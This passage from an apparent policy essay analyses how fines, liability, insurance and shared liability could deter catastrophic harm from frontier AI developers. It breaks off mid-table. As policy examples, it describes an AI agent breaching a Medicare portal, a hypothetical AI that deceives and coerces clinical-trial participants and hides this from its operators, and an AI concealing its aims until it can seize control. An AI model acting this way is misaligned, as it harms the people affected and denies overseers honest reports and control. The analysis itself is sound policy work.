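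Without a discount for reporting, a developer can expect to pay less by staying silent. Suppose a Californian developer has broken its own safety framework, and reporting the resulting incident would reveal this. If it reports, it pays up to $1 million for the violation. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it pays up to $2 million, because failing to report is a second violation. At the maximum penalties, the developer expects to pay less by staying silent unless the chance of being found out is above 50 per cent. The attorney general can ask for less than the maximum, but a company deciding whether to report would want to know the discount in advance.

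Discounts also work only for violations that the company knows about. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on companies that may avoid looking for their employees' offences because discovering and reporting them would make the company liable. AI developers could have the same reason not to check their agents' logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and heavy penalties for violations found this way might discourage further reviews. A separate duty to monitor would help, with a penalty for missing logs whether or not anything went wrong.

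### Why penalties should rise with severity

Marginal deterrence means giving someone who is already breaking a rule a reason not to do something worse. If a company would pay the same fine for reporting an incident late as for hiding it, it has no reason to report the incident after missing the deadline. Polinsky and Shavell show that when offenders can choose between a lesser and a greater violation, the best fine for the lesser one is somewhat lower than it would be if that were the only violation possible. The lower fine leads a few more people to commit the lesser violation, but it also leads others to choose it over the greater one.

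The EU Act's maximum fines vary by violation. Another issue of Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists them as 7 per cent of turnover for prohibited practices, 3 per cent for breaches by general-purpose model providers, and 1 per cent for giving authorities misleading information in other cases. The 3 per cent maximum for general-purpose model providers covers both a missing safeguard and a misleading answer about it. A developer that already expects the maximum fine may therefore have little more to lose by lying, unless the Commission punishes the lie separately. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a violation, so it can preserve marginal deterrence by keeping the maximum for the worst cases. California has much less room to do this, because its $1 million maximum covers everything from a late document to a concealed disaster.

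Larger fines also make concealment more valuable. When the fine is $600 million, cutting the chance of detection from 20 to 10 per cent saves a company $60 million on average, which can justify spending heavily on lawyers and careful record-keeping. With a $1 million fine, the same cut saves $100,000. This is a reason to combine high fines with strong inspection powers and a separate penalty for deceit, not to keep fines trivial.

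Some companies might leave the European market instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds in its model that a strict minimum safety level can cause a provider to exit the market, though the model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. The $20 billion company is unlikely to give up $4 billion of European sales to save $40 million on a safeguard, but a start-up with few European customers might leave. Europe would then lose its leverage over the start-up but might still face the danger, since a model in another country can attack a European power grid.

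### Evidence from pollution control

AI enforcement is too new to have a record, but economists have studied the enforcement of pollution rules for decades. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. For plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions.

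Adding inspections alone achieved less. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists doubled the inspection rate for a random group of Gujarat plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits went to plants at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on plants it suspected. The economists estimated that inspections the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

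Fines seem to work partly by deterring other companies. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied American pulp and paper mills and estimated that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The study was observational, so its estimate is less secure than the Indian ones.

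The finding about fines may transfer well, because there are only a few frontier developers and all of them will notice when the Commission fines one. The finding about auditors seems relevant too, since AI companies often choose who evaluates their models. But AI inspectors can't measure danger and compare it with a numerical limit, as pollution inspectors can with emissions. They also have little history to help them decide which laboratory to suspect, so their early inspections may be closer to the random visits in Gujarat than to the targeted ones. All three studies measured frequent, ordinary violations, so they can't show how much enforcement reduces the chance of a rare disaster.

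### Would a choice of rules reveal more?

The economist Roland Fryer thinks the present laws require the wrong kind of information. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 newspaper article, he argues that regulators can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that companies exploit this. If every developer has to file the same documents, a careless developer's paperwork can look as good as a careful one's. He also reports working with companies that dropped hiring algorithms that were fairer than human judgment because the legal risk wasn't worth it.

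His remedy is to offer developers a menu of rules and learn from what they choose. Suppose a developer can either give an auditor full access and pay a $500 million penalty if the auditor finds a serious problem, or skip the audit and accept full liability for any harm. A careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of failing the audit and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. It expects to lose $5 million under the audit and $10 million under liability, so it picks the audit. A reckless developer has a 40 per cent chance of failing the audit and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe. It expects to lose $200 million under the audit and $100 million under liability, so it picks liability and reveals that it is dangerous.

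This is clever and better than requiring identical paperwork from everyone, but uniform duties still have some value. The AI Office sent its formal requests after it found the companies' documents inadequate, and common reporting rules make companies easier to compare. The menu also assumes that developers know how dangerous they are, but OpenAI took weeks to learn what its own agent had done in Australia. The larger problem is that the potential liability must be high enough to deter reckless developers from choosing that option. If neither developer can pay more than $5 billion, liability costs the careful one $500,000 on average and the reckless one $5 million. Both then choose liability, and the regulator cannot tell them apart.

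## What deters a harm too large for the company to pay for?

Fryer's menu stops working when developers can't pay for the harm they might cause. Lawyers call these developers judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one because either would take everything they have.

Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion creates a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the loss happens, the developer pays $50 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $950 billion. Its expected liability is therefore $50 million, or 5 per cent of the expected harm. That share equals the developer's assets divided by the loss. It does not depend on the probability, so better estimates of the odds would not raise it.

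Some developers belong to conglomerates worth more than $1 trillion, but a court may let victims claim only against the subsidiary that built the model. A company's market value also depends on the profits investors expect, and much of it could disappear after a catastrophe.

### Too much risk and too little care

Judgment-proof companies take on too many dangerous activities. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Our developer would release the dangerous model for any profit above $50 million, even though the expected harm is $1 billion.

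Companies that can't pay for the full harm also take too little care. A safeguard that halves the chance of the $1 trillion loss, from 0.1% to 0.05%, is worth $500 million to society but only $25 million to a developer with $50 billion in assets. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, l the loss and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)l, which means spending until one more dollar reduces the probability by only 1/l. A risk-neutral company minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it stops when one more dollar reduces the probability by 1/y. In this example, the developer takes an extra precaution only if it is at least twenty times as cost-effective as society requires.

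Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, where a company pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Enough care therefore removes the liability altogether, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a payment less likely. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this to defend negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. One of his examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible loss of $200 billion and three safety programmes. The last two columns below add each programme's cost to the expected loss under strict liability.

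| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the developer | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. If a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million on it. That is less than $60 million, so the developer adopts the advanced programme.

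If the court demands the comprehensive programme, complying costs the developer $200 million, and it does better by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. Complying would be worthwhile only if the developer had at least about $30 billion in assets. A stricter standard may therefore reduce the care that a judgment-proof company takes. These figures don't support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme.

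### Liability after harm or rules before it

The government can enforce a safety rule before any harm occurs, so regulation can work even when a company couldn't pay for a catastrophe. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

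Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, understand their models better than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. The Medicare breach suggests that their knowledge advantage may be modest. Companies' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation for catastrophes, but it matters little for ordinary harms.

Regulation also has an advantage because a developer might never be sued. After an attack with a biological weapon, victims might never learn which model helped the attacker. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, says American courts are also unsure whether an AI model counts as a product, and has drafted a bill that would treat it as one. Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only when someone sues, while inspectors have to visit everybody. But the saving is small when there are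 only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, rather than millions of drivers.

By these criteria, liability is well suited to most ordinary AI harms, and regulation to catastrophes. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that either system can work better than the other, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies may escape a lawsuit or fail to pay in full, but that using both is generally best. A regulator who knows only the average danger can set a minimum standard, and liability gives unusually dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

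Legal scholars disagree about how large a role tort law should play in governing AI. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should play a supporting role. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replied that it should be central.

### Charging for catastrophes that didn't happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that no court can make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the legal system. He proposes charging developers for that risk in smaller cases. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. If a smaller accident suggested that the system could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

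Suppose releasing a model creates $1 billion of expected harm that no court could compensate, and a 10 per cent chance of a related smaller case that a court could handle. Punitive damages of $10 billion in the smaller case would make the developer's expected payment $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. This calculation uses the formula for the best fine, h/p, but p is now the chance of a smaller case rather than the chance of detection.

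In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm, and awards each participant an extra $20 million in punitive damages. That is enough to deter the company only if a case like this was certain to reach court. If the chance was 10 per cent, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion, or $200 million per participant.

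American law doesn't yet allow this use of punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the victim's loss. In the clinical trial, the damages would be 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts could change the rule but would rather have legislatures do it, because developers must know about the liability before they decide what to release.

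Some near misses would produce no lawsuit. Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly gets into a database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend money investigating. American tort law offers the owner no remedy. OpenAI's agent did something similar to the Medicare portal, so Weil's punitive damages wouldn't cover such a breach in the United States unless legislators also widened the grounds for suing.

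### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability. Weil replies that every policy needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. The jury has the advantage of making its estimate later, after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

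Random errors in jury awards weaken deterrence when the developer can't pay the largest awards. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil says that juries needn't be accurate, because developers respond to the payment they expect, and errors in both directions cancel out as long as juries aren't biased. This would be right if developers could pay any award. But suppose the correct award against our $50 billion developer is $30 billion, and nine juries in ten award nothing while the tenth awards $300 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer expects to pay only $5 billion, because it can pay at most $50 billion in the tenth case.

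Estimates of catastrophic risk vary so much that this could be a serious problem. But Weil is right that regulators face the same uncertainty. They can reduce it a little by asking a narrower question, such as whether a particular safeguard is worth $40 million.

### Fewer warnings without less danger

A developer could also avoid punitive damages by preventing only the smaller accidents. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of a $10 billion award, suppose a filter cuts the chance of a smaller accident to 1 per cent but leaves the catastrophe just as likely. The filter saves the developer $900 million on average, but it also makes society less likely to get a warning before the catastrophe. To restore deterrence, the court would have to raise the award to $100 billion, which the developer can't pay.

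Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. He proposes higher punitive damages when preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That helps, but the jury must judge how the two kinds of failure are connected, which researchers may not know.

Liability, like fines, can also discourage developers from looking for danger. As Ramakrishnan argues, a company's safety tests create evidence for the people who sue it. Weil's proposal could make this worse, because an internal memo that put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent could support a $2 billion award. Developers would then have a reason not to write the memo, although society depends on them to discover most of these risks.

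*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models this problem for fines. A company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, and the regulator can act only after the product is on sale. If the expected harm is large, the regulator makes the best decisions when it can impose the largest possible fines and ban products without proof of harm. But then the company doesn't investigate, because it would lose all its profit to the fine if it proved its product harmful and would have the product banned if it proved nothing. Smaller fines would give it a reason to investigate, but the regulator would then make worse decisions.

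### Catastrophes without a smaller case

The required award grows as smaller cases become less likely. With $1 billion of expected uncompensable harm, our $50 billion developer can't pay enough if the chance of a smaller case is below 2 per cent. An AI system that concealed its aims until it could seize control might give no warning, in which case the expected payment would be zero. This is the proposal's most serious gap, because it leaves out some of the worst outcomes people fear.

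Weil acknowledges the gap and, in *The limits of liability* (2024), lists several others. Developers might move to countries with weaker liability. Governments often have immunity from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Some harms have no plausible defendant. For example, a company might publish research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leading laboratory might then take less care.

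A large judgment could even make a developer more reckless. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to lose an $80 billion lawsuit. It has nothing more to lose, so it may rush out a dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. He suggests extra damages for developers that failed to hire independent auditors, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. But he doubts these reforms would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

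Weil thinks regulation would damage innovation more than strict liability would for the same reduction in risk. Weil argues that nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so a regulator can only require methods that already exist, whereas strict liability rewards a developer for inventing better ones. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores the benefits AI gives to people who pay the developer nothing. Weil would subsidise those benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would stop its model from writing useful code that a criminal might misuse.

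Weil's proposal should work best for wealthy developers whose dangerous systems fail often in small ways that reveal the danger. One example is a badly supervised agent that keeps breaking into other people's computers. If a system behaves well until it causes a disaster, regulators would need to act before the disaster.

### When insurers reduce risk

A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe could buy insurance, but it has little reason to. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought insurance for a $100,000 loss, 70 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. For the $50 billion developer facing a $1 trillion loss, the share is 95 per cent. In Shavell's model, risk-neutral companies that can't pay for the whole loss buy no liability insurance.

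Shavell (2005) analyses minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance. An asset minimum of $1 trillion would exclude nearly every developer, however careful. Weil prefers compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could then deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the risk or investors to put up enough capital.

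Insurance makes a developer more careful only if the insurer can observe its precautions. A fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be $1 billion. An insurer that sees a safeguard that halves the risk can cut the premium by $500 million, so the developer will pay up to the safeguard's full value to society. If the insurer cannot observe the safeguard, the premium stays the same and the developer gains nothing from adding it, whereas an uninsured developer would have paid up to $25 million for it. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer can easily check that a safety device is present but may not know how well the utility trains its operators. AI insurers could probably verify a filter more easily than the quality of a laboratory's internal testing.

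*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's influence outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge dangerous ones more, refuse cover and pay for safety research. They have the most room to improve safety where companies are judgment-proof, overconfident or racing one another. But insurers have also underpriced cover to win business, and encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality or hide information.

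Trout, who works for an AI insurer, recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual they own together. A single insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to compete. He would also bar each developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, since that would leave the risk inside the company.

### Why heavy tails undermine pooling

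Insurers normally make losses predictable by pooling them. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss each year. It expects ten claims a year, totalling $100 million, and $200 million will almost always cover them. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and one flaw would hit them all, the average annual loss is still $100 million. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

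This concern is realistic because three providers of AI models account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Insurers have never charged for most of their present AI exposure, because it comes from older policies that don't mention AI. Some are now excluding AI from coverage. Past claims are also a poor guide to prices, since the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months.

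Heavy-tailed losses are hard to pool even when they are independent. If five developers each paid the fair premium of $1 billion a year, the insurer would need 200 years of premiums to pay for one $1 trillion loss, but the catastrophe could happen in the first year. In the 2024 interview, Weil put the largest available policies at about $10 billion. That would compensate for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, the figure American agencies use as the value of a statistical life.

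Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* supports making AI companies pay for physical harm regardless of fault (strict liability) only if, among other conditions, the remaining risk is insurable and doesn't strike many customers at once. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) warns that strict liability can hurt the people it protects if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

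Trout and Koyejo's group, which includes people from insurers, universities and AI companies, thinks insurers could offer cover worth billions by 2030 if they share data and standards. For the largest losses, it suggests a mutual insurer for developers, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Bonds could increase the money available for claims, but investors would need to be paid for taking on a risk that nobody can price well.

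### Nuclear power and the state as insurer

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance but limited their liability, leaving the public to bear losses above the limit. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, sees this arrangement as a successful precedent for AI. He argues that clear liability and compulsory insurance give insurers a reason to study the danger and promote safer designs, although he doesn't expect insurers to replace regulators. Under his proposal, the state would handle risks that no private insurer can cover, as it already does for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

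Weil rejects the nuclear precedent because regulators knew how to make nuclear plants safe, so they could rely on rules and use insurance to compensate victims. He wants AI liability to deter harm, and limiting liability weakens that deterrent. A $10 billion limit would cut our developer's expected liability from $50 million to $10 million. Trout's argument could still hold if insurers checked developers much more carefully than courts do, but an insurer liable for only $10 billion also has little reason to worry about the remaining $990 billion of harm.

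A state insurer of last resort could deter a harm too large for the company to pay for by charging the company for cover. If the state covered the harm for free, it would subsidise risk. The fair premium for losses between $50 billion and $1 trillion is $950 million, and a developer that halved the risk should get half of it back. The premium acts as a tax on risk and does not depend on a smaller accident happening first. However, the state must estimate the probability of such a loss, and the developer has an incentive to argue that it is low. State money can't compensate for human extinction, though the premium could still make extinction less likely.

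### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one AI company can't fully pay for a catastrophe it causes, the others should pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The proposal is modeled on the funds through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's policies.

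The table compares the expected payments for the $1 trillion loss under several arrangements. It assumes five developers worth $50 billion each.

| Arrangement | Expected cost to developers and insurers | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $50 million | 5% |
| Liability limited to $10 billion, fully insured | $10 million | 1% |
| Compulsory insurance of $10 billion on top of the developer's assets | $60 million | 6% |
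| Shared residual liability | $250 million | 25% |
| Ordinary liability plus a fair premium to a state insurer | $1 billion | 100% |

Sharing the bill raises the companies' total expected loss to $250 million, but the developer that creates the danger still expects to lose only $50 million. Its four rivals expect to lose the other $200 million. Any extra deterrence must therefore come from the rivals, who might demand audits, agree on common safety practices or share research that makes everyone's models safer. But each rival would rather let another pay for the monitoring, and companies that compete fiercely may not let each other inspect their unreleased models. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to make cooperation easier.

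Sharing the bill could also encourage recklessness if rivals paid part of it while the responsible developer still had money. Friedman's main answer is to make that developer exhaust its own funds first. He also sees an advantage in any recklessness that remains, because it gives rivals a stronger reason to intervene. That seems optimistic for a race in which each company already fears falling behind. The formula for dividing the bill also needs care, because if it counts only computing power and revenue, a developer that adds an expensive safeguard owes as much as before.

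### Research that targets extreme risk

Liability may also steer safety research in the wrong direction. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) model AI-powered products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cause ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. They find that making companies pay more than the harm done in ordinary accidents can raise welfare, even if it reduces research, because it discourages companies from giving the AI too much autonomy. When research lowers the AI's general risk in a balanced way, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research. When research targets only the extreme risk, liability can't achieve full efficiency, and Chen and Hua conclude in the version published in *The Economic Journal* that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

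A simple example, separate from their model, shows how this could happen. A developer expects to cause $500 million of ordinary harm, which it can pay for, and our usual $1 billion of catastrophic harm, of which it would pay $50 million. It can fund one of two projects that cost the same. A general project reduces both kinds of harm by 20 per cent, and a targeted project halves the catastrophic harm but doesn't reduce ordinary harm. The targeted project is better for society because it prevents $500 million of expected harm, compared with $300 million for the general project. But the general project saves the developer more, reducing its expected liability by $110 million instead of $25 million.

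Doubling the damages for ordinary accidents would raise the saving from the general project to $210 million but leave the saving from the targeted one at $25 million. Weil's punitive damages could have the same effect if courts awarded them for accidents that the general project prevents. A regulator could instead require the targeted project, or forbid the release until the developer had reduced the extreme risk. To do that well, the regulator would need to know that the targeted project existed and worked, and perhaps only the developer knows that.

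## Does cost-benefit analysis work for heavy-tailed harm?

A regulator that orders a developer to reduce extreme risk has to judge how much the reduction is worth. The standard model requires a finite value for h, the expected harm from a violation. If harm is heavy-tailed, h may be infinite, or finite but almost entirely dependent on losses that nobody has seen.

### How the tail controls the average

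Economists often describe heavy tails with a Pareto distribution. If every incident costs at least $1 million, the chance that an incident costs more than x million dollars is 1/x^α, where α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail.

If the index α is above 1, the mean loss in millions of dollars is α/(α − 1). That is $2 million at an index of 2 and $11 million at 1.1. If the index is 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

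Real losses presumably have some limit, so the last column of the table caps each loss at $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year.

| Tail index | Incidents above $1 billion | Mean loss without a limit | Mean loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | $11 million | $9.4 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | $19 million |
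| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | Infinite | $20 billion |

A safeguard that costs $15 million and prevents one average incident is worth buying at a tail index of 1 but not at 1.1. At 0.5, the regulator should pay a thousand times more for the same safeguard than at 1. Nearly all of the extra value comes from incidents that cost more than $1 trillion, which at 0.5 are only one in a thousand but make up 95 per cent of the mean.

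The limit also matters more as the tail gets heavier. Raising it tenfold, to $1 quadrillion, adds about $2 million to the mean when the index is 1, but raises the mean from $20 billion to $63 billion when the index is 0.5.

### Why past incidents cannot settle the index

Suppose a regulator estimates an index of 1 from records of 100 incidents. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true index could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. With the $100 trillion limit, the mean loss is $195 million at an index of 0.8 and $6 million at 1.2.

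Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes one curve describes both small and enormous losses. The largest of the 100 losses would typically be around $150 million, which is little evidence about losses a million times larger. Suppose the index is really 2, but each incident also has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a $100 trillion catastrophe. That chance raises the mean from $2 million to $102 million, yet after recording 10,000 incidents the regulator would still have a 99 per cent chance of never having seen the catastrophe.

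The economist Martin Weitzman found the same problem in climate forecasts in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). He fitted two probability curves to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both gave a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. For warming of at least 10°C, the heavy-tailed Pareto curve gave a chance of 1.4 per cent, and the thin-tailed normal curve gave 7 in 10 million. Evidence about moderate warming can't easily show which curve is right.

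AI also changes quickly, so losses from chatbots that could only write text may be little help in predicting losses from agents that can move money or break into computers.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns how much people should give up now to be better off in an uncertain future.

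If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, the model sets the value of an extra unit of future consumption at C^−η, where η measures risk aversion. An extra unit is therefore worth more to people who have less. If η is 2, a rough but common estimate, it is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1 per cent of what they had. The amount people should give up today for one certain extra unit in the future is the average of C^−η, multiplied by a discount factor.

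Suppose that y, the logarithm of C, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If people know how wide the curve is, the average value of an extra unit is finite, because as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises.

People must estimate the width from a finite number of observations, n, so there is always some chance that the true curve is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the normal curve into Student's t. The two curves are almost alike in the middle, but the tail of the t curve shrinks only as a power of y, in proportion to |y|^−(n+k), where k stands for prior knowledge. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially as y falls, which is eventually faster than any power of y can shrink, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite for every finite n.

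Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and tied it to a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to a whole civilisation. With this minimum, the amount people should give up is finite, so he didn't conclude that they should give up everything. Under his theorem, the amount grows without limit as λ does.

One of Weitzman's examples shows how much λ matters. If the probability of a catastrophe that ends all life is 0.005 and η is 2, people should pay a share of consumption equal to 0.005λ/(1 + 0.005λ) to avoid it. Weitzman used a λ of 1,000, which gives 83 per cent. A λ of 100, about the size of ordinary estimates for one person's life, gives 33 per cent, and a λ of 10,000 gives 98 per cent. Nobody knows which λ is right for a civilisation, and more data on past disasters wouldn't help to choose one.

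Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes besides climate change, which worried him most. He compared these risks by how much people already know about them. Asteroids worried him less because astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. By that test, AI now looks more like climate change than like asteroids, since nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

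### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that heavy tails produce an infinite answer only if the harm people suffer also grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Nordhaus thought this second assumption led to absurd choices. Suppose an asteroid might destroy humanity, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay that even if the probability of impact is 10^−20 or far lower. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is extremely expensive.

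He also looked for heavy tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For declines in output of more than about 15 per cent, he estimated a tail index of 4.2. In his simplified version of the theorem, the answer is infinite only if η exceeds the index by more than 1, so η would have to be above 5.2. For declines of more than 70 per cent, the estimated index was 2.4 and the threshold 3.4. Both thresholds are well above the value of 2 that Weitzman used for η. The data are useful evidence about wars and commodity crashes, but they don't include a collapse of the whole world economy.

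Nordhaus's most useful point for a regulator is that the dismal theorem doesn't show what to do about an infinite expected loss. For example, if no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however bad they are.

He suggested a test, using the example of building codes near an earthquake fault. Planners might start by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and decide to ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis, lowering the threshold to 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the best distance stays near 100 metres, the planners can ignore the tail. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, there is no best policy.

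### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman agreed that capping the possible harm removes the infinity, but he objected that the answer then depends on the cap, which people choose with very little evidence. In the 2011 article he declined to defend the theorem's particular mathematics. He argued that the underlying issue is whether the probabilities fall faster than the damage rises, and that the same issue would arise in many other models.

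Nordhaus and Weitzman are each right for a different range of probabilities. With a λ of 1,000, society should pay only a tenth of a cent to avoid Nordhaus's asteroid, given a probability of 10^−20 and world consumption of $100 trillion. Any finite limit therefore removes the absurdity. But when the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 200, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 still increases the payment from a third of all consumption to five-sixths. Many estimates of the risk from AI are much closer to 1 in 200 than to 10^−20, so Weitzman's worry is more relevant here.

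### Which objections survive

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) reviewed the objections and found that only the one about unlimited harm holds up.

Several critics had argued that the theorem doesn't matter for policy. If people can move consumption into the future with certainty, an infinite answer only means that they should move some, and the best amount is still finite. Millner replied that nobody can do this with certainty, because cutting emissions makes disaster less likely but guarantees nothing. He therefore modelled a policy that thins the tail, and found three possible results. The benefit of spending a little more may be finite at every level of spending. It may be infinite up to some level and finite above it, in which case society should spend at least that much. Or it may be infinite at every level, so that there is no level at which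 to stop.

Other critics doubted the heavy tail itself, because physics may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner accepted this, but pointed out that limited warming could still reduce consumption to zero. Standard models avoid that result only by assuming that some consumption would survive even at temperatures that boil blood. If risk aversion is at least 1, any positive probability of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite.

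By contrast, no fact about the climate can answer the objection to unlimited harm. Economists chose the formula C^−η largely for convenience, and the theory of rational choice doesn't require it. Millner showed that a similar formula with a limit on harm always gives a finite answer. He also cited a theorem showing that if harm is limited, sufficiently improbable events can't change which policy is best.

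That last result offers limited reassurance, because what counts as "sufficiently improbable" depends on the limit on losses. In our earlier example, the fourth inspector cost $80,000 more than the ordinary harm prevented. If the worst possible loss is $100 trillion, the agency can ignore the inspector's effect on the probability of that loss only if the effect is smaller than about 1 in a billion.

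### What enforcement prevents

If h is infinite, any increase in detection that would deter at least one more firm has infinite benefit. The regulator should then keep hiring inspectors, whatever the expense, until every firm complies. The same argument would justify unlimited spending on a whistleblower hotline, or on anything else that deters even one violation.

But a regulator only needs to know how much harm a particular measure prevents, and this can be finite even when the total harm is not. The table compares three hypothetical measures by the harm they prevent for each incident that would otherwise have happened. A filter halves the number of incidents that cost less than $10 million and has no effect on larger ones. Audits halve the number of incidents of every size. Containment, such as limiting what an agent can reach, makes large losses rarer and so raises the tail index by 0.1.

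| Measure | Index 1, no limit | Index 1, $100 trillion limit | Index 0.5, $100 trillion limit |
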